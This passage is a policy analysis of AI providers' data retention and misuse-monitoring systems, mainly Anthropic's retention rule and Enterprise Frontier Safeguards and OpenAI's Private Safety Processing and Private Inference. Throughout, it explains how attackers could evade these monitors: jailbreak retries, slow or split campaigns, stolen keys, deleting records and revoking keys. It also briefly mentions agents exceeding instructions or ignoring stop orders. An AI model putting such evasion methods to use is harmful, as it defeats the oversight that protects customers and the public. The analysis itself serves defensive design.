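Lutkus was concerned about privileged legal documents, medical records and financial data. He argued that lawyers have a professional duty to understand such a change before using the model for client work. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) went further and claimed that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR. That claim is too strong, since the GDPR covers personal data rather than trade secrets and permits necessary storage. A company could still reasonably doubt that storing everything for 30 days was necessary.

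Contracts seem to have been the more practical obstacle. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports feedback from more than 100 customers. For these businesses, adding a vendor that holds sensitive data means notifying all their own customers, updating contracts and meeting internal rules on storage and audits. Some are also subject to rules about who may see privileged or non-public material, so even a careful reviewer at Anthropic would not be allowed to read it.

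### The "unpopular" forecast and the exemptions

In its August risk report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic expected the rule to be "unpopular" with customers used to zero retention and to pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt the same rule. Anthropic still called retention "essential" for detecting attacks that span multiple requests.

Customers had already been objecting for two months when the report came out on 14 August, so the first half of its forecast was hardly a prediction. The point about competitors was more prescient. OpenAI previewed its Private Safety Processing system on 19 August, and news that Anthropic planned to soften its rule came the next day.

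Anthropic withdrew both models on 12 June after a US export control directive and restored Fable on 1 July, according to Lutkus. By the time the exemptions began on 1 September, customers had used Fable under the original terms for only a little over two months, including the few days before the withdrawal.

According to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, Anthropic had already decided not to apply the rule to Opus 5. In September it gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 until a replacement system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, was ready. Anthropic notified the organisations it considered eligible. The others stayed under the 30-day rule, so retention terms for the same model could differ between customers.

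Willing's headline extended the September exemption to Mythos, but Anthropic announced it only for Fable. By early December, Anthropic listed versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos as covered models. All six still required 30-day retention, and ordinary ZDR was available for them only with Anthropic's express authorisation. Eligible organisations could instead use them under the replacement system, which Anthropic began rolling out in an early version on 23 November. That system kept the 30-day retention period but let customers store the text in their own cloud accounts, as Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. A partner using Mythos without that system or a special authorisation still had to accept the June terms.

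### Whether the provider has to hold the text

Anthropic seems right that software must be able to compare requests over time and across accounts, but this does not mean the provider has to keep the full text or store it on its own servers.

A provider could often detect best-of-N jailbreaking while storing much less than the full text of prompts. At the hypothetical success rate of 1%, about 297 of 300 attempts would fail. Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results even under ZDR, so if the classifiers flagged the failures, a count of flags per account would reveal the attack. If they did not, the provider could keep a similarity fingerprint of each prompt. Changing one letter of a prompt completely changes an ordinary hash but only slightly changes a similarity fingerprint, so 300 near-copies would stand out. A determined attacker could avoid detection by rewriting each prompt more thoroughly.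 The fingerprints would also reveal something about what customers had written, but much less than the prompts themselves.

Espionage divided into harmless-looking tasks is harder to detect this way. The classifier may give every task a low score, and the provider may not know which details matter until it discovers the pattern weeks later. It would then need the text, or at least a detailed summary.

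A failure at Anthropic shows why keeping the text can be useful. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, classifiers meant to block biological misuse were switched off for the traffic of outside data workers from May 2025 to April 2026. The same fault stopped Anthropic from recording what the classifiers would have flagged. Because Anthropic had kept transcripts, it could review them with a newer model, which flagged 62 that were not deliberate safety tests. Anthropic found no concerning misuse in them. A log of classifier scores would not have made this review possible, because there were no scores to record. However, the transcripts were of contractors' conversations, not a customer's confidential work.

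There is a good case for storing the text somewhere, but Anthropic's own arrangements suggest that Anthropic doesn't have to be the one holding it. AWS and Google already held the text for their customers under the June rule, and the replacement system lets customers hold it themselves. The provider's detection software needs to be able to read a complete record, whoever holds it.

Central storage has one advantage, which is that it makes it easier to detect a thief who spreads requests over several customers' stolen keys. If each customer holds its own text, the detection software has to pass information between customers, such as fingerprints or network addresses. But the original rule would have had the same problem with a thief who used keys for Anthropic's API, Bedrock and Google Cloud.

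The September exemption is also hard to reconcile with calling retention "essential". For about 12 weeks, eligible customers could use Fable without either the 30-day store or its replacement. Anthropic may have judged these customers unlikely to misuse the model, but its argument about stolen credentials applies to large, reputable companies too, and their keys are probably among the most attractive to steal. The exemption suggests that Anthropic was willing to go without retention for some customers when the commercial cost became high enough, though it does not show that retention is useless.

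### Why 30 days

In its published explanations, Anthropic argues for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" but doesn't explain why catching the attacks it has in mind would take 30 days specifically. Thirty days was already its standard limit for API traffic, so it most likely extended an existing practice. Using the same period was practical because the storage and deletion systems already existed and most customers already accepted the 30-day limit.

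A 30-day log holds a whole attack only if the provider discovers the attack within 30 days of its start. For a three-week attack, such as the one criminals ran with a stolen key, the provider would have nine days after the end to notice. For a month-long campaign, it would have to notice on the last day. A later discovery can still be useful, because even the final week of text may identify the attacker.

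To justify a particular retention period, a provider could publish how long its past investigations took and what share of the harmful requests it would have lost with 7, 14, 30 or 90 days of storage. Customers could fairly ask for 14 days if that would have preserved nearly everything, but 30 days would be hard to defend as long enough if many attacks had started months earlier. The classifiers for outside data workers were off for eleven months, so a 30-day store would have let Anthropic recheck only the last month of that traffic.

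Keeping text for longer also achieves little if nobody examines it. According to the blogger's commentary, Anthropic's monitors sampled only 0.2% of one large category of internal agent requests. Anthropic may check customers' traffic much more thoroughly, but customers can't tell that from the retention period alone.

### Other ways to set the tiers

Anthropic varies its retention rule by model capability. A provider or customer could also vary the storage period by customer, type of action or kind of data.

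| Basis for the tier | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model capability | Anthropic's covered models | Harm done with ordinary models |
| Customer | Google's logging exemption for customers with a Master Agreement | Stolen keys and dishonest employees at trusted companies |
| Type of action | Longer storage for payments than for searches | Harmless-looking earlier steps that explain the action |
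| Kind of data | Metadata kept for years, text for weeks | The text of any incident discovered late |

Basing retention on capability limits the loss of privacy to the models with which a single misuse could do the most damage, and the rule is simple to enforce because the provider always knows which model it is running. But only one of the cases in Anthropic's September misuse report involved Fable or Mythos, so most of the misuse Anthropic considered notable fell outside the rule. This may be partly because those models were new and had stronger safeguards. An attacker could also give the suspicious part of a job to an older model under ZDR and use Fable only for the difficult, innocent-looking part.

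The boundary will also be difficult to maintain as models improve. Anthropic describes covered models both as a step up from earlier generations and as models with capabilities similar to Mythos. If the rule covers every model with similar capabilities, cheap models will eventually qualify and the rule will apply to most traffic. But if a model must also be a step up from earlier generations, a later one could be just as dangerous as Fable 5 and still be exempt because it was not a large advance.

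Giving different customers different retention terms is commercially attractive, because the companies most likely to object to retention are often the ones a provider trusts most. It works badly against an intruder who steals a customer's key, because the intruder also gets that customer's privileges. It can also leave a small clinic with weaker confidentiality than a large bank, although the clinic's patient records are just as sensitive.

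Anthropic already sets different retention periods for different kinds of data in many of its products. It keeps batch jobs for 29 days, cached output schemas for up to 24 hours after their last use, and the activity feed in its compliance interface for six years. Transcripts of Claude Code and Cowork sessions on employees' computers can also stay in that interface for six years by default, unless the customer sets a shorter period or the sessions are under ZDR. Many customers may accept six years of records for their own compliance teams more readily than 30 days for a provider's safety team, which would mean that the length of storage is not their only concern.

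For the invoice agent, setting retention periods by action would work best. The bank is better placed to do this than the provider because it knows which tools move money, while the provider sees only the names the bank gave them. A rule based on capability could easily miss the false payment, because paying invoices does not require a model like Fable. But the bank would have to keep more than the payment call, whose details are already in the payment system. It could store every session for 14 days, and any session that contained a payment for 90. On day 45 it would then still have the fraudster's email, the register lookup and the approval that came before call 140.

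## OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Private Inference

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing uses software to check a customer's text for misuse without showing the text to OpenAI's staff, who see only a short alert. The software compares the customer's related requests over time, while the text stays in storage that the customer controls or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. A companion system, Private Inference, is meant to hide the text from OpenAI even while a model is processing it.

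OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026 and promised a rollout and a technical white paper the following month. The rollout began in September, but OpenAI does not appear to have published the white paper by early December. Most public information about the system comes from the August announcement, a press briefing and short reports about the later tests. The system is for eligible business and API customers, and according to Axios it does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* relayed a Bloomberg report that the early testers included Microsoft and the data company Databricks.

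### Where the text stays and what OpenAI receives

For ZDR customers, the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option in which OpenAI stores the text, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. In the announcement, "ZDR deployments" refers only to storage that customers control, so a bank whose policy forbids any storage by the provider would probably have to choose customer-controlled storage.

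In both cases, somebody has to store the text. Under ordinary ZDR, a customer can keep nothing, but software can compare this week's requests with last week's only if last week's still exist in some form. A customer that kept no prompts would presumably have to start keeping them, and OpenAI has not said for how long.

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of what comparing conversations is meant to catch. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they may be preparation for an attack. OpenAI also wants to catch agents that keep acting after being told to stop. In those cases, the customer may have done nothing wrong.

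When the software finds such a pattern, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. These contain very little information. With eight categories and four levels of severity (invented numbers), they would carry at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits, about as much as a single letter of the alphabet. But how much they reveal depends on how OpenAI defines the categories. "Discusses an unannounced merger" would reveal far more about a bank's business than "possible cyber attack". *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* criticised both companies for not disclosing what they count as unsafe. A customer would be wise to ask for the list of categories and for notice before OpenAI changes it.

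### One alert, from detection to appeal

Suppose somebody uses the bank's API account to ask Houze's two sets of questions, one on Monday and the other on Thursday. Based on OpenAI's description, the alert would proceed roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI's existing checks look at each request separately and let both through.
2. The new software reads Monday's text from storage, compares it with Thursday's and finds the pattern.
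3. OpenAI learns that the bank's account has triggered, say, a high-severity cyber alert. The bank's security team receives the full alert.
4. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act. It has not published which actions follow from which alerts, but its existing terms already let it end ZDR on particular models for one customer.
5. The bank investigates with its own records. It may find an authorised test of its defences, a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen API key.
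6. The bank can appeal, and it can choose to send OpenAI the relevant text, perhaps with the contract for the security test. It can also refuse.

OpenAI has not explained who decides appeals, how long they take, or whether the bank can keep using the model in the meantime. A week's suspension of an agent that pays suppliers every day could cost more than the original misuse.

Requests made with the stolen key never pass through the bank's software. OpenAI's diagram shows an API request entering Private Safety Processing, which suggests that OpenAI's system writes the copy to the customer's storage. If so, the thief's prompts would be stored there, and the bank could find out whom he had attacked. If the bank's own software has to write the copy, the storage would contain none of the thief's requests for the cross-session check to read.

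### Where the checking software might run

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* pointed out that promising employees can't see the text is weaker than promising the company's systems can't see it. Software has to decrypt the text before scanning it. OpenAI has not disclosed where the decryption happens, and its announcement is compatible with at least three arrangements.

| Where the software runs | How it gets readable text | Main weakness |
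|---|---|---|
| The customer's servers | The customer's system decrypts the text locally | A dishonest customer could tamper with the software |
| OpenAI's ordinary servers | The customer's key service decrypts the text when OpenAI's software asks | The customer relies on OpenAI's access rules to keep staff out |
| Isolated hardware | The key service releases a key only to software the customer has approved | Everybody relies on the hardware and on a review of the software |

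Isolated hardware seems the most likely long-term answer. In a talk abstract in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, proposes using encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation to run safety checks without routine human access. The abstract does not say that Private Safety Processing already works this way.

Controlling the keys gives the customer only limited freedom. If the bank withdrew its key, it would also lock out the safety check, and OpenAI would presumably stop giving the bank access to the models that depend on that check.

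### What Private Inference adds

OpenAI introduced Private Inference at its developer conference on 29 September 2026 as part of OpenAI Private Intelligence, a package that also includes Private Safety Processing. On 25 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of business customers was testing it. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the product page lists it as an alpha and that OpenAI is adding hardware for a wider launch. The day after the announcement, *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how it built the system, who was testing it, when it would launch or what it would cost.

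It addresses a gap in ordinary encryption, which protects text on a disk or crossing a network. A processor normally has to decrypt the text to work on it, so an administrator with full control of the server could copy it from memory. ZDR does not prevent this, since under it OpenAI only promises not to store the text afterwards.

Confidential computing is designed to close this gap. The processor sets aside an isolated area of memory, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts everything in it with a key that stays inside the chip. Other software on the server, including the operating system, can read only encrypted data. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* explains that this is meant to keep data from the provider even if the provider has root access, the highest level of control over a machine. Apple and Meta already use similar designs for some of their AI features.

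Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those too. OpenAI's earlier post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* argued for extending it to AI chips. OpenAI had its own reason to want this. The same hardware can keep a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) encrypted until the GPU loads them, so Private Inference could protect OpenAI's weights as well as the bank's invoices.

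### How attestation works

Isolated hardware is of little use to the bank unless it can tell that its prompts are really going there. Attestation provides the evidence. Phala's *Private Inference*, a product page from a company that sells a similar service, describes a version that runs on the customer's side. In general, the process works like this:

1. When the environment starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it and combines the fingerprints into one value.
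2. The bank's software sends a new random number, so that nobody can answer with an old recording.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the random number, the combined fingerprint and an encryption key created inside the environment.
4. The bank checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the fingerprint with a list of versions it accepts.
5. If everything matches, the bank encrypts its prompt so that only that environment can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

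The combined fingerprint works like the hash chain for the bank's log, so the same toy function (triple the previous fingerprint, add the next code, keep the last four digits) can illustrate it. Suppose OpenAI replaced the approved model server with one that secretly saved prompts.

| Component | Approved code | Fingerprint | Code after the swap | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 4102 | 4102 | 4102 | 4102 |
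| Operating system | 7713 | 0019 | 7713 | 0019 |
| Model server | 2056 | 2113 | 2916 | 2973 |
| Safety checker | 9001 | 5340 | 9001 | 7920 |

The bank expects 5340, receives 7920 and refuses to send the invoice.

The encrypted connection also has to end inside the environment. If it ended at a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, the load balancer could read every prompt. The GPU's identity has to be verified separately from the main processor's. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source research prototype, combines attestation of both with a secure channel and a tamper-proof log of software versions. On Llama-3 8B, a small model, OpenPcc's own steps added a single-digit percentage to the GPU's processing time for each request. That figure excludes the overhead of the confidential hardware itself, and a model as large as OpenAI's would need many GPUs.

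### A safety check inside the sealed hardware

Private Inference would hide prompts from an ordinary safety system as well as from OpenAI's staff, so the safety check has to run inside the protected environment. In the example above, the combined fingerprint includes the safety checker. The checker would read the decrypted prompt alongside the model and output only the category and severity. Removing the checker, or modifying it to output whole prompts, would change the fingerprint.

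To compare Monday's request with Thursday's, the checker also needs to keep a record of Monday's. It could encrypt the text, or a summary of it, before storing it. On Thursday it would request the key from the bank's key service, which would release the key only after checking the attestation. No OpenAI employee would need the key. This design is plausible but undocumented, since OpenAI has not confirmed how its two systems fit together.

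A design like this would still leave the bank trusting several parties.

| What the bank wants to know | Whether it can check | Whom it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Is this genuine isolated hardware? | Yes, from the signature | The chip maker, for a sound design and safe signing keys |
| Is the approved software running? | Yes, from the fingerprint | Whoever approved that version |
| Does the software keep or leak text? | Only if it or an auditor can examine the code | OpenAI or the auditor |
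| Does the alert contain only two fields? | Only by examining the code or the outgoing data | OpenAI or the auditor |
| Can OpenAI see the time, size and account of a request? | It should assume so | OpenAI |

Examining the code is the weakest point in practice. The bank can use a fingerprint to identify a program but not to learn what it does, and each update changes the fingerprint. The bank could review every update before accepting it, which would be slow, or accept any version that OpenAI signs, which would again require trusting OpenAI. Tetali lists software updates among the open challenges, along with appeals and incidents. A public log of approved versions would help, because OpenAI could not secretly give one customer a special version.

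*Is private inference real yet?* publishes test results for companies that sell private inference, including Venice and NEAR. Venice returned no attestation for one model with "e2ee" (end-to-end encryption) in its name, and a test of another timed out. According to the page, passing a test does not prove that the whole path is private. The gateway in front of NEAR's models had relied on an address that the operator could rewrite. NEAR removed that reliance in spring 2026 and made the gateway verify each model server, but the page still rates the problem as "narrowed, not closed".

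Chip makers have also had to fix weaknesses in earlier trusted execution environments, and the company running the data centre has physical access to the machines. Private Inference would make it much harder, though not impossible, for OpenAI to search a customer's prompts secretly, which is an improvement on a written promise.

### Acting on an alert without seeing the evidence

OpenAI cannot easily confirm an alert that has no text attached. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that the August announcement gave no details on handling false positives, and OpenAI does not appear to have published detection or false-positive rates for the system since.

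Suppose 20,000 accounts use the system and five of them belong to attackers. If the software flags 80% of the attackers and 0.5% of the innocent accounts (these rates are also invented), OpenAI will receive 4 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. Only about 4% of the flagged accounts belong to attackers, so suspending all of them would be hard to defend.

Now suppose OpenAI asks all 104 to explain. The attackers refuse, 90 of the innocent customers send enough text to clear themselves, and the other 10 cannot share anything, for instance because they are law firms with privileged documents. Attackers hold 4 of the 14 unexplained accounts, or about 29%. A refusal is therefore a good reason to look harder at an account, but most of those who refuse would be innocent. OpenAI could restrict these accounts to less capable models for a while instead of cutting them off.

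Sanchit Vir Gogia of the research firm Greyhound, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), defends the general approach. He argues that security teams have worked from derived indicators for a generation and that the difficulty is verification rather than feasibility. But a security team that receives an alert can usually open the underlying log, whereas OpenAI has to request it from the customer suspected of misuse.

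Error rates are also hard to measure, because someone has to read the flagged text to tell whether an alert is false, and OpenAI can't. It would learn whether alerts were correct mainly from appeals, which innocent customers are more likely to file than guilty ones. OpenAI could instead run simulated attacks, split across sessions, in test accounts and publish how many the software detected. To measure false alarms, it could ask a group of customers to review every alert they received in a month and report the totals. Neither test would require OpenAI to read a real customer's prompts.

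### When the customer is the attacker

A customer that is itself the wrongdoer controls the evidence against it, and can ignore the request to explain, send a doctored transcript or delete everything. The software has already read the original text by then, so none of this would undo the alert, and OpenAI could still close the account.

OpenAI loses the ability to investigate misuse in detail. When Anthropic investigated the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, it learned which organisations the group had targeted and how the attackers had disguised their work. With only a category, a severity and some metadata, Anthropic could have banned the accounts but would have struggled to warn the victims. Retaining text on the provider's side is most valuable in such cases, and OpenAI has not offered a substitute. It could reserve its most dangerous models for customers whose identity it has checked, so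 that the police would at least know whom to question.

An attacker could also try to defeat the comparison by deleting Monday's text before Thursday. OpenAI could guard against this by keeping a count or fingerprint of the stored records and refusing further requests when some were missing. It would then be retaining some data about the records, though not the text.

### What the system has to remember

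Gogia makes the general point that no system can detect behaviour over time without remembering something. Private Safety Processing moves most of that memory to the customer. CBINEWS reports his summary of the difference from Anthropic's original rule: Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. (Anthropic has since developed a comparable system of its own, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.)

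"Zero data retention" is still an accurate name, apart from the existing exception for flagged images, if the text is stored only on the customer's servers. The name would be less accurate with OpenAI's storage option, because OpenAI would hold the encrypted text. A court could order OpenAI to preserve it, as one did with deleted chats in 2025, although OpenAI's staff could not read it without the customer's key. A litigant would probably seek the text from the customer instead.

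An opponent suing OpenAI might still be able to obtain text that customers hold. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* noted that neither company had addressed this question. The opponent could argue that OpenAI controls the text because it has a contractual right to scan it. OpenAI would have a good reply, since its software can extract only an alert, but no court seems to have decided the point.

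Neither system gives the bank a complete record of what its agent did. Gogia describes Private Safety Processing as abuse detection, not a forensic record for the customer, and says OpenAI never claimed otherwise. The false payment at call 140 would probably not trigger an alert, and the storage that the software scans would help an investigator only if it still held the text on day 45. Private Inference would not change this. However, an attested service could attach a signed receipt to each reply, as Phala's does, and the receipts might help Harrow Paper's expert check the bank's log.

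## Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September 2026, two weeks after OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, and opened a public beta on 23 November. In both systems, the provider designs the software that looks for misuse and the customer holds the text. Under EFS, companies that use Fable or Mythos still have to keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, but they keep them in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys.

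When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a record that Anthropic calls a Safety Case, and the customer's staff assess it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses.

Only organisations that Anthropic considers eligible can use EFS, and the sign-up page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, says that applying does not guarantee access. Anthropic now calls its older ZDR arrangement "Legacy ZDR".

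### From a request to a Safety Case

Suppose the bank moves its invoice agent to Fable 5.2 and sets up EFS. The reports on the beta describe roughly the following process:

1. The bank's software sends a prompt. Anthropic's existing safety checks still look at each request as it arrives.
2. The model replies. The provider writes a copy of the exchange to the bank's storage and promptly deletes its own temporary copy. The stored record can include the model's reasoning as well as the prompt and the reply.
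3. The record stays in the bank's cloud account for 30 days. The bank decides who has access to the account and keeps a log of that access.
4. The monitoring software reads the stored records from time to time and looks for patterns across requests.
5. If it finds one, it creates a Safety Case giving the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID of each flagged transcript. The bank can collect the case from its storage or through an API, and can feed it into the system where its analysts already see other security alerts.
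6. Anthropic receives an alert of its own and some metadata, but not the transcripts.
7. The bank's staff assess the case and report back to Anthropic.

The software looks for attempts to develop hacking tools or biological weapons and for signs that somebody has stolen the customer's credentials. It also looks for agents that exceed their instructions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

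Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most capable models, told Metz that the software would do occasional 15-minute scans. This could mean that a scan takes 15 minutes or that one starts every 15 minutes. Even if one starts every 15 minutes, a thief who sent three requests a second with the bank's API key could make 2,700 requests between scans. The published descriptions do not suggest that a Safety Case stops the traffic by itself. The bank could program its systems to disable a key whenever a case about stolen credentials arrives, but a false alarm would then stop its supplier payments.

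An attacker could also try to avoid detection by working slowly. Anthropic says the scans cover "a rolling window of traffic" but doesn't give its length. The window is presumably no longer than 30 days, because customers don't have to keep older records. If an attacker carried out the three steps of a job 20 days apart, the store would never have to hold all three at once.

At the launch, Anthropic cited the GTG-10007 campaign as an example of what single-request checks miss. But a hacking group is unlikely to qualify for EFS in its own name, so the new scans would probably cover its requests only if it used an eligible company's keys. If a thief used the bank's key, the bank's own log would not include his requests, but this storage should, because the provider writes the copies.

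If the thief split the work across ten companies' keys, the records would be in ten separate stores. The launch reports describe a search for patterns across requests, not across customers. Anthropic might compare customers using the metadata it receives, but it has not said whether it does.

### Who runs the checks

The company that runs the monitoring depends on where the customer buys the model.

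| Where the customer gets the model | Who runs the checks | Status in the beta |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Anthropic | Available |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Available |
| Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic | Probably available |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | Available |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Available |
| Microsoft Foundry | Not yet settled | Planned |

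For the first three rows, Anthropic is the data processor, the company that handles the text on the customer's behalf. The text passes through Anthropic's systems on its way to the model and again when the software scans it. Help Net Security reports that only automated monitoring systems can read the conversations on the provider's side, and that staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot review them. The launch reports do not mention confidential computing, so the bank has to trust the provider's access rules to keep staff out.

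On Bedrock and on Google's own version, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment. Turow's description of Anthropic software "run by the cloud service" fits these deployments best. Turow said that Anthropic would get an alert too, but if all the data stays with Amazon, the alert may go to Amazon instead. A bank that cares about the difference should ask which company receives the alert and which metadata comes with it.

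Before the beta opened, AWS promised ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 to Bedrock customers eligible for EFS, but only until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS planned to store all their traffic for up to 30 days, with an option for customers to use their own storage and keys. AWS employees may read traffic flagged by a classifier if it comes from customers outside the programme. AWS said it does not share the retained text with the companies that make the models.

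In September, Anthropic planned to support Claude Code and Claude Enterprise, its chat product for companies, as well as the cloud platforms. Help Net Security's list of launch platforms included neither product. The bank could therefore have EFS for its invoice agent but not for its employees' chats.

### Features outside the coverage

On Anthropic's own platform, EFS covers requests that go through the Messages API, the ordinary interface for sending a prompt and getting a reply. Many features that fall outside older ZDR contracts fall outside EFS too, but the two arrangements sometimes treat them differently. Anthropic lists these effects:

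| Feature | What happens under EFS |
|---|---|
| Batch jobs | Anthropic refuses new batches |
| Anthropic's hosted agents | Sessions do not run |
| Conversations held in Anthropic's memory between requests | Anthropic blocks some requests, and the customer has to send the full conversation instead |
| Uploaded files, code execution, MCP connector | The customer should not rely on the API to block them, and the data follows each feature's own retention rules |
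| Fixed output formats on Fable and Mythos | Unavailable if the customer uses its own encryption key |

Refusing a batch job is safer for the customer than accepting and storing it, as Anthropic does under Legacy ZDR. But an engineer who uploads a supplier's contract as a file could still take it outside the arrangement without being warned.

The last row of the table matters for the invoice agent because Anthropic uses the same mechanism to make the model's reply match a fixed output format and to make tool calls match a template. If the bank wants its own key, it probably has to give up this guarantee for `send_payment` and rely on its own software to check that each call has a valid amount and account number, which the software should check either way.

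Anthropic's two-year retention rule for flagged prompts and replies seems to apply to EFS too, since its retention page lists no exception. This appears to conflict with the promise that nobody at Anthropic or its cloud partners keeps a copy once the text is in the customer's storage. The promise may apply only to text that the existing checks let through. A customer could reasonably ask Anthropic for a contract term exempting it from the two-year rule.

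Customers also have to choose the right settings. In September, Anthropic described customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as three separate options. A company that asked only for its own storage might assume that it had also ended human review, so it would benefit from checking the review setting.

### What it costs

Anthropic does not charge for EFS, and using it does not change model prices or usage limits. The customer pays its cloud provider for storing, reading and writing the records, for encryption key operations, and for moving data out of the cloud. Turow expected the storage fees to be "immaterial" compared with what customers already pay for cloud storage.

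A rough calculation suggests that he is right about storage. Suppose a company makes a million requests a day and each record takes up 25 kilobytes. Thirty days of records come to 750 gigabytes, which costs about $15 a month at 2 cents a gigabyte. (The volumes are invented, and the prices are only roughly those of a large cloud company.)

The cost of moving the data depends on how often the software fetches each record. At 9 cents a gigabyte, sending each record out of the cloud once would cost about $68 a month. Refetching the full 30 days of records every 15 minutes would cost about $194,000 a month. Anthropic presumably designed the software to avoid this, either by reading only new records or by running inside the same cloud.

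Staff time may well cost more than either. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says the customer must now staff the alert queue. If a company ran 20,000 agent sessions a day and the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, its analysts would have to clear 20 false alarms a day. At half an hour each, that would take ten hours, more than one full-time workday. Anthropic bore this cost when its own reviewers read the flagged text.

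### Whether the bank can read its own store

Two reports on the beta give conflicting accounts of who can read the stored records. The Brazilian business magazine Exame reported in *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) that, according to Anthropic's documentation, the records are in a protected format that the customer's own staff cannot read directly. Abdullahi wrote in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts.

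Anthropic's retention documentation supports Exame's account. It says the stored material, called "Sealed Safety Data", goes to the customer's storage. The word "sealed" would make little sense if any administrator with the bank's key could open the files, but the documentation does not specify who can unseal them.

Abdullahi may still be partly right. A Safety Case lists transcript IDs, so an analyst could find the same exchanges in the bank's own log if that log records the provider's IDs. Anthropic might also give customers a controlled way to open the transcripts in a case. In September it promised that customers could review what the automated systems had detected, and Turow spoke of alerts with details about the related transcript data. Either arrangement would let the bank's staff review flagged transcripts without giving them unrestricted access to the store.

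Two layers of encryption would explain how the bank can hold the keys to records it cannot read. The provider's software could encrypt each record with its own key and write it to the bank's storage, where the cloud service would encrypt it again with the bank's key. The bank could then block all access by withdrawing its key, but that key alone would remove only the outer layer of encryption. This is a guess at the design, but it is consistent with both claims.

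One plausible reason for Anthropic to seal the records is that they can include the model's reasoning, which a competitor could use to train a rival model. Claude Code already removes that reasoning from the logs it exports to customers. Sealing also stops a curious administrator from reading colleagues' conversations.

The bank should therefore treat the store as data for detecting misuse, not as an audit log. At call 140, the agent's instruction to pay the fraudster would have gone into the bank's storage in a form its investigators probably could not read, and the record would have expired before anybody noticed the loss. Paying an invoice isn't in any category the software looks for, so there would have been no Safety Case. To trace the source of the false account number, the bank would need its own readable log, such as Salesforce's audit trail, and would have to keep it for longer.

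It would need one for compliance too. If the bank ran its hiring agent on Fable, 30 days of sealed records would not meet the EU AI Act's six-month minimum.

The sealed records could still matter in a lawsuit. They are in the bank's account, so if Harrow Paper complained within 30 days, the bank's duty to preserve evidence might cover them even though its staff could not open them. The bank's lawyers would probably want to suspend deletion before arguing about who may read the records. For Harrow Paper, a sealed record might be better evidence than the bank's ordinary log, because the bank could have deleted the sealed record but would have struggled to rewrite it. However, someone would have to unseal it, and Harrow Paper has no contract with Anthropic.

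### Deleting data, revoking a key or ignoring an alert

Because customers have custody, they can interfere with the monitoring. Anthropic's retention page and the launch reports do not describe the consequences of doing so, so the likely outcomes must be inferred from the general terms and from how the system works.

If the bank deleted records after a week, it would no longer meet the 30-day condition for using Fable. Anthropic's API checks the retention setting, but a customer can have the right setting and still delete individual files. The monitoring software would detect the deletions only if it kept a count of the records that should exist.

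An employee might delete the files to hide his own misuse. The bank could protect itself by letting very few people delete them, or by using write-once storage with a 30-day limit, if EFS supports it. The bank's cloud audit log should also show who deleted what.

If someone asked the bank to erase their personal data, it could hardly search sealed files for their name. This may be less of a problem than it seems, because the GDPR normally gives the bank a month to respond, and most of the records would have expired by then.

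Revoking the key would stop the scans, because the software could no longer decrypt anything. The provider would know immediately that something was wrong, but not why. The bank might be replacing a key it believed was stolen, or an intruder with administrator rights might be trying to stop the monitoring. Cutting off access to the model immediately would penalize the bank for an ordinary security measure if it was only replacing a key, but a grace period of several hours would give an intruder time to work unobserved. A sensible rule might be to allow a short grace period only if a replacement key is ready.

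Holding the key gives the bank a way to check on the provider. For customer-managed keys in general, Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with Google Cloud KMS* says that the customer's cloud audit log records Anthropic's calls to the key. If the same is true of EFS, the bank could count those calls and ask why there were 500 on a day when it expected 96 (one every 15 minutes). The calls would not show what the software did with the text.

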